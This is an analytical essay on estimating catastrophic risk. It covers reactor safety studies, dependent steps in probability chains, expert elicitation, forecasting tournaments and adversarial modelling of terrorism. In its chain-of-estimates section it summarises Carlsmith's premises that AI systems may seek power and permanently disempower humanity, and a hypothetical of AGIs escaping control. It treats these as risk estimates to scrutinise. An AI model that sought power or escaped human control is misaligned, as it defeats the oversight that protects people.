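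Some in the industry had thought his figure much too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. If that applied to core melts, the rate would be one in 240,000 reactor-years, and the chance of a melt in 5,000 reactor-years would have been only 2 per cent. Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". That is a fair judgement of many of the component estimates, but a single melt cannot confirm the overall rate to within a factor of five.

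### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives the right answer if each one is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step on its own instead.

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives 1.6 per cent overall. The blogger titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the links between stages (*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*). Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 50 per cent. But a candidate who survives it is probably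 strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving all six is 27 per cent.

Links between failures matter even more when the probabilities are small, as they did for the mortgages that defaulted together. If three reactors at one site each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, which was Rasmussen's estimate, all three would melt down in the same year about once in eight trillion years. At Fukushima, a single tsunami caused three reactors to melt down.

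Models of AI risk have the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs that could be correlated, and that most current models treat all of them as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If every step must succeed, ignoring such links makes the overall estimate too low. Ignoring other links can make it too high, for example when an attacker's first step sets off an alarm and makes the second harder.

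Nobody has the data to estimate 45 correlations well. Jackson and colleagues warn that including correlations can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. This is a practical reason to use fewer steps.

### Paths that nobody drew

Leaving out paths to an accident makes the estimated total risk too low, and Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible in principle to list every path for a reactor. They wanted analysts to show that any omitted paths added little to the risk, and they doubted Rasmussen's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing.

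They had a recent example in the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 important to safety. The operators could not monitor the reactor normally, but they made emergency repairs and shut it down. The fire was evidence that a neglected path could be serious, and that people could rescue a plant in ways the model left out.

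Rasmussen's team had good reason to think their list was nearly complete. A large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and fuel melts only if cooling fails or the reactor produces more heat than the cooling can remove. Any path they had missed would still have to involve one of those two conditions, so the team could concentrate on what might cause either one. AI risk modellers know of no comparable condition that every catastrophe would require.

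### Arguments that may be wrong

Even a complete list of independent steps can rest on a mistaken theory or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a formula for this danger. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument behind the calculation. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other. The chance of each is the chance that the argument is in that state, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Adding them gives:

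P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

A safety report gives only the first of these four quantities. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's writers refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly move.

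A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also give examples of serious errors by capable people:

- Lord Kelvin estimated from its loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
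- American physicists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower true risk is right for moderate estimates, where the formula usually makes little difference. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves far more room for error above it than below it. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own reasoning. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure that this reasoning was wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

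### The Large Hadron Collider

The main case was the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it started, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Physicists calculated that an older collider in New York State had a chance below two in a billion a year of creating "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk limit it was meant to establish. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out a flaw. The argument had not allowed for the fact that nobody could observe their own planet after it had been destroyed. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion a year,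 so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

Physicists offered three arguments that the new collider was safe from black holes. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, current theory implies that they could not shed their electric charge, and the effects of cosmic rays would already have revealed charged ones. If they were both stable and neutral, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the previous one fails, so together they are much stronger than any one of them. As with other dependent steps, how much stronger depends on whether the arguments share assumptions.

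Ord and colleagues then asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

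Whether the collider counts as safe depends on that last probability, and they admitted that people have very little idea what it is. Someone who puts it at one in a million would call the collider safe. The formula shows which number a doubter should ask about, but not its value. The collider has run since then without harm, but that outcome was nearly certain on either side's figures.

### Chains for AI catastrophe

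Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied a chain to a case with no record and no tested parts. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power works.
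2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

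Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about 5 per cent. In a note of May 2022, he raised the estimate to above 10 per cent. Six equally likely steps give 5 per cent if each has a 61 per cent chance and 10 per cent if each has a 68 per cent chance, so adding seven points to each step doubles the result. Few people can tell 61 from 68 per cent on questions like these, and Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable".

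The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who habitually answers "80 per cent" will put the chance of catastrophe at 51 per cent if it takes three steps, 26 per cent if it takes six and 7 per cent if it takes twelve. If an analyst splits each of three steps in two, the answers should rise to about 89 per cent to keep the total unchanged, but people may not raise them that far. The same habit can also produce a high estimate of the risk. If survival needs six things to go right and each is given an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 74 per cent.

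In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates reached a much lower figure from a similar chain. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) and set no deadline, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
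|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
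| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, because a single low answer makes the product low however high the others are. About one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. The simple average stayed at perhaps 15 per cent, but the geometric mean, which Bates used as the headline figure, was 1.6 per cent.

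The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.2 per cent. The geometric mean is 2 per cent, but the overall chance is the simple average, 10.1 per cent. Across 2,000 worlds, half with each chance, 202 would suffer a catastrophe. The 1.6 per cent therefore fairly describes a typical simulated result, but it is not the probability of catastrophe. It does not support Bates's conclusion that the real risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think. Bates does say that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent gives fair betting odds, and prefers to emphasise the spread.

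Drawing each answer from a different person also removes any link between them. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Imagine a pessimist who gives two steps 90 per cent each and an optimist who gives them 10 per cent each:

| Treatment of the answers | Simple average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each person's answers together | 41% | 9% |
| Mix the answers at random | 25% | 9% |

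Mixing lowers the simple average because it creates forecasters who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others. The geometric mean is the same with or without mixing, so it cannot reflect dependence between the steps.

Bates's model also leaves out paths to catastrophe, because it assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If people build ten, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. The flawed-argument formula gives no clear correction to these estimates, because they are moderate. If Carlsmith's 5 per cent has a one in five chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk in that case is anywhere from zero to 50 per cent, the overall risk is between 4 and 14 per cent.

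### When the steps change the answer

A chain of estimates limits what people can reasonably believe when the evidence for its steps doesn't depend on what they already think of the conclusion. Records of pump failures, for example, would have been the same whatever an engineer thought of nuclear power. Rasmussen's team used them to reach conclusions that surprised both supporters and opponents. They found that core melts were more likely than experts had expected, that most would do less harm than people feared, and that small leaks deserved more attention than large ones. Their ranking of the paths to an accident was easier to defend than their estimate of the total risk, because an error that affected every path by a similar factor wouldn't change the order.

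A chain of estimates mostly restates what a person already believes when that person guesses every step with the conclusion in mind. Bates took the closeness of 18.7 and 23.2 per cent as a sign that the answers were consistent. One would also expect the figures to be close if people had chosen estimates for the steps to fit a total they already believed. This could be tested by asking people for the total, showing them new evidence about one step, and seeing whether they accept the recalculated total.

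Bates's chain is still useful for locating a disagreement. The self-described experts gave estimates close to the whole group's on most steps but were much more pessimistic about whether people could stop a dangerous AGI from taking over. Replacing their figure for that step with the group's would lower their product from 29.6 to 22.2 per cent and close about two-thirds of the gap between them and the group.

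## Whether expert judgement can stand in for data

Bates's estimate rested on the guesses of 42 people, and nobody had tested whether they were good at estimating probabilities. Engineers face a similar problem when they have no failure records for a part and must ask a specialist. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model, which tests experts before relying on them. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. It is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, a fixed procedure for asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers.

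### Cooke's classical model

Analysts ask each expert two sets of questions. The target questions are those the analysts need answered but have no data for. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. In one American study, 48 experts on food-borne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the true number was 200).

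For every question, an expert gives three values: the 5th percentile, the 50th percentile (the median) and the 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest value, a 45 per cent chance of being between the lowest and the median, a 45 per cent chance of being between the median and the highest, and a 5 per cent chance of being above the highest.

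Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how analysts score the answers. For accuracy, they count how many true values fell into each interval and compare the shares with the shares they should have found:

D = 2 × M × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s/p),

where M is the number of calibration questions, s is the share of true values that fell into an interval and p is the share that should have. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least that large through bad luck. A score near 1 is therefore good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

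An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so analysts also score informativeness. They compare the expert's answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over the whole plausible scale, and narrower ranges score higher. Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness, and analysts can give zero weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off such as 0.05.

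Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions about percentages by giving a range. To keep the arithmetic simple, every range is centred on 50 per cent.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Width of range | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 40 points | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 20 points | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
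| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 10 points | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

For expert A, D is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.1 ln 2), or about 0.9, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83 per cent of the time. Expert C's narrow ranges missed six true values out of ten when they should have missed about one, which gives a D of 15. C has the highest informativeness score but still gets no weight, because accuracy scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness scores usually differ much less.

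The equal weights for A and B are less meaningful than they look. Hanea and Nane warn that with ten questions, the difference between 0.83 and 0.39 means very little. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges, but one scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 because four of that expert's medians are exactly right, and the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions and advise using the score to find badly calibrated experts rather than to rank good ones.

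Finally, the analysts combine the experts' answers to each target question by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. Averaging the percentiles instead can produce a range that none of the experts thinks likely. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their percentiles gives 5 to 6. For the ground-beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, whereas the median of the combined distributions was close to the true value of 200.

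### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Other procedures put more effort into discussion than into testing. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes one of these, the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

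The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is shorter. Each expert makes a private estimate, discusses with the group why the estimates differ, and then makes a second private estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates without asking the group to agree. Analysts can add calibration questions and weight the experts by their scores, but the protocol does not require this.

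Discussion is good at removing accidental disagreement, such as when two experts define "cyberattack" differently. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. But a group can converge on a shared mistake, and without test questions no one can tell whether it has done that or learned something.

### How well weighting works

Most experts have done poorly when their judgement was tested. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies that had used the classical model since 2006 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, even on questions about their own fields. Hanea and Nane report that in older studies 73 per cent of 322 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, a level that well-calibrated experts should fall below only about one time in twenty.

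Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used 49 studies involving 530 experts to test whether it helps to give the better experts more weight. They set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting by performance did better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights made no difference, the chance of such a result would be less than one in five million.

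Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' scores differed only by luck. If they did, shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel should not change the spread of scores. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so some experts are better at these judgements than others.

Performance weighting helps mostly by narrowing the ranges. On the test questions, it had a lower average accuracy score than equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54). *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, an earlier analysis of 33 of the studies, similarly found that performance weighting gave about twice the information but three-quarters of the accuracy score. Cooke and colleagues consider this clearly better because they judge the two methods by the product of accuracy and informativeness, which is also the basis for the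 weights. Someone preparing for a catastrophe might reasonably disagree, since a range that misses the true value could do more harm than one that is unnecessarily wide.

Distance from the true value is a more neutral test, because the weights are not based on it. A plain average of the experts' medians typically missed by 65 per cent more than the median of the performance-weighted distributions. That comparison favours performance weighting, since the same questions were used to set the weights. But the plain average also missed by 46 per cent more than the median of equally weighted distributions, which need no calibration questions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions instead of averaging medians.

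### From test questions to the real one

None of this shows that the weighted panel is right about the target questions. Cooke and colleagues took their test questions from the same sets as the questions that determined the weights, and all of them had known answers. A risk analyst wants to estimate a quantity whose value is not yet known, and how closely the calibration questions resemble it is a matter of judgement.

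Hanea and Nane say the best calibration question is a prediction in exactly the same field as the target, such as a vaccination rate due in an official report next month. The last resort is a question about the past in a neighbouring field. In one study, analysts wanted to know what a parasite would do to an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. They had no data on that pairing, so they tested the experts on the same parasite in another oyster species and on a related parasite in the same oyster species. The choice seems sensible, but Hanea and Nane say nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate between neighbouring fields.

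Experts' accuracy can depend on the type of question. In two studies, the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities were related.

Analysts could test experts who estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by asking them to predict next year's benchmark scores or the number of AI incidents that companies will report, but it is hard to say why skill at either should carry over to estimating the risk of extinction. Analysts have also nearly always used the classical model for quantities on a continuous scale. Extinction is a yes-or-no event, and reliable accuracy scores for such events require many more calibration questions.

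### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust an expert's intuition. They had reached opposite views of experts, Kahneman by studying the errors of confident professionals and Klein by studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition requires long practice, with prompt and clear feedback on which cues to trust, in an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues.

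Buildings burn in recognisable ways, and a fire commander soon sees whether a decision worked. Long-range political forecasters have neither such regular patterns nor such quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is a poor guide to skill, and that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job but not another. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts but poor at sensing fraud.

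AI researchers get feedback on how fast systems improve, since new test results appear every few months. They get no feedback on extinction, and the systems they have experience with may be a poor guide to more capable ones. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so they do not rule out a good explicit argument about AI risk. But they do give a doubter a reason to ask for that argument instead of accepting the expert's number alone.

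### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They spent four months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

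According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that the disagreement about AI was partly about how dangerous the world is in general.

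In an accompanying survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the questions asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. When readers of the announcement raised this result, an Institute employee replied that the wording probably had less effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views. That is plausible, but the discussion cited no test of it. Even a much smaller effect could explain the eightfold difference between the two groups' medians if it influenced one group more.

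### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly serious damage to things like democracy or privacy.

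On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and they gave every risk more than 5 per cent. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

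1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) = 0.89.

Using the published averages for the five most severe risks, which range from 12.8 to 21.5 per cent, raises this to 93 per cent. Probably few of the experts believed that a catastrophe was nearly certain by 2030. The risks overlap heavily, since a biological weapon designed with AI would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between AI companies could cause several of the other harms. If every other catastrophe happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent.

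Saeri and colleagues caution that they did not ask for the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. This also makes the survey harder to check. If the risks were independent, the panel's estimates would imply at most an 11 per cent chance that none of the outcomes occurs by 2030, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the estimates. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be 78.5 per cent, and seeing none would be little evidence either way.

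They also describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Yet they argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk. To accept that argument, a regulator would have to treat the 10 per cent as roughly accurate, which the survey provides no way to test.

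News coverage of the result left out part of the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the top figure as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The experts' figure also covered financial losses above $100 billion and catastrophes in which nobody dies.

### Comparing the panels

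Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel of AI experts look far lower, but they are for a much larger catastrophe. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's median as 0.3 per cent by 2030 for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. That is over 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues' threshold was one million.

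| Panel | Harm from AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | By 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Institute's expert panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Institute's expert panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
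| Institute's expert panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The 62 per cent comes from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This survey allows a closer comparison because it uses the same financial threshold as Saeri and colleagues and a far lower one for deaths. The Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that any kind of AI risk would cause such an event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave nearly as high a chance of more severe harm from just one of 24 risks. Definitions therefore explain much of the difference between 0.3 and 21.5 per cent, but probably not all of it.

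Some of the remainder may come from the kind of average used. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers raise much more than medians, and their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Their top level also includes political and social harms, which the Institute's definitions of a catastrophe and a harm event leave out.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

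Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but some forecasts of AI progress can be checked each year, and most have underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

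The same unexpectedly fast progress affected all four of those questions, so they are not four separate tests. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than either of two simple forecasts, that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Both groups expected too much of some climate technologies.

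In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

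Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that median forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best system scored 40.7 per cent. On a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Feedback also seems to help, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

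These errors matter for risk because the Institute's experts think faster progress is more dangerous. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10 per cent of people by 2030 is 0.08 per cent if AI advances slowly and 1 per cent if it advances rapidly. Someone who thinks the panel has again underestimated the pace could therefore raise its 0.3 per cent estimate, but only to about 1 per cent if they accept the panel's view of the danger. To justify a higher figure, they would need a reason to think the experts also underestimate the danger of rapid progress.

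### AI models as forecasters

AI systems can now make these forecasts themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of real forecasting questions. But the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

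Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' complaints that the benchmark favours questions with plenty of data, at which AI excels. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.) Forecasters also see the current prediction-market price on some of the questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Matching superforecasters on those questions may therefore require little more than copying the market.

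The Institute now publishes forecasts of catastrophe from four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, and the Institute's human experts had said 2 per cent. The models have no more data on such catastrophes than people do. Their training data also includes what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with human experts is not independent confirmation.

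Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi panel with AI models as the experts and asked it to predict various AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with the true scores hidden. The two strongest models' predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. The predicted ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, which shows that the panel had been using relevant knowledge.

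Such a panel is cheap enough to question again whenever the evidence changes, unlike most human panels. But Lorenz and Fritz accept that they can check its estimates of unobservable quantities only indirectly, by testing the panel on similar quantities and seeing whether it responds sensibly to evidence. Cooke's calibration questions have the same limitation with human experts.

### Whether short-run skill transfers

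If accurate short-run forecasters agreed about the long run, their view would deserve extra weight. The Institute looked for such a pattern in the tournament, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

This is weak evidence that skill does not transfer, because participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions, several of them closely related, are too few to identify the best forecasters with confidence. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, ordinary scores also barely change when a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction would not have shown whether the better forecasters were right.

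Past accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the AI experts' 3 per cent, even though the experts have the better record on AI progress. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The results will help to show whether forecasters who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, but the extinction forecasts run to 2100.

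## Whether probabilities survive an opponent who adapts

The tournament's forecasters had little power to change the events they forecast. But a government that estimates where terrorists will strike uses the estimate to place guards, and terrorists can watch where the guards go.

### Two targets and one team of guards

Suppose a city has two likely targets and one team of guards. An attack would kill 300 people at an unguarded airport or 200 at an unguarded railway station, but nobody at a guarded target. Analysts estimate an 80 per cent chance that the next attack will be at the airport. Guarding the station would leave 0.80 × 300 = 240 expected deaths, and guarding the airport would leave 0.20 × 200 = 40, so the city guards the airport.

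The attackers see the guards, go to the station and kill 200 people, five times the expected number. The analysts may have judged the attackers' original plans perfectly, but the city used their estimate to predict what the attackers would do after the guards moved. A new estimate has the same problem, because if the city moves its guards to the station, the attackers can kill 300 people at the airport.

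One solution comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each morning the city picks the guards' post at random, choosing the airport with probability q and the station otherwise. An attack on the airport then kills 300 × (1 − q) people on average, and an attack on the station kills 200 × q. Both averages are 120 when q is 0.6, so attackers who know this probability but not that morning's choice gain nothing by switching targets.

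In the same solution, the attackers choose the airport 40 per cent of the time, since any other share would give the city a reason to move its guards. That prediction is much harder to defend than the 120 deaths. It assumes that the attackers want to kill as many people as possible, that both sides agree on the casualty estimates of 300 and 200, and that each side knows what the other knows. Attackers who cared only about the station as a symbol would go there every time. The 40 per cent would then be wrong, but the average would still be 120 deaths, because that figure requires only that the casualty estimates are right, that there is no third target and that the day's post stays secret.

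### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release, such as anthrax, to guide spending on defence. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the method, which the Department borrowed from reactor safety. The method used an event tree with 17 stages, from how often terrorists begin an attack to whether anyone detects it. Experts supplied the probabilities at every stage, including those where terrorists choose a target or an agent. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path by the expected deaths and ranked the agents by the totals.

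The Department had asked the National Research Council to review the work. In 2008 the Council's committee rejected how the work treated terrorists' choices, writing that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the Department's model, if scientists found that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the expected deaths would rise but terrorists would be no more likely to choose it.

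Some of the faults had nothing to do with adaptation. If terrorists had a 90 per cent chance of getting away with each further attack, the Department's formula implied that they would carry out 1.25 attacks on average before someone stopped them. A corrected formula gave 91, but the right answer was 10. The Department also scaled the agents' risks to add up to 1 and did not publish the scaling factor. As the National Academies chapter points out, a programme that cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of these scaled results.

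Five committee members objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small chance of choosing the World Trade Center by a small chance of using planes. This is one of their weaker arguments. Any attack described in detail is improbable, and an event tree is supposed to add up the probabilities of a great many attacks. A more serious flaw is that the method keeps its probabilities fixed when the defences change.

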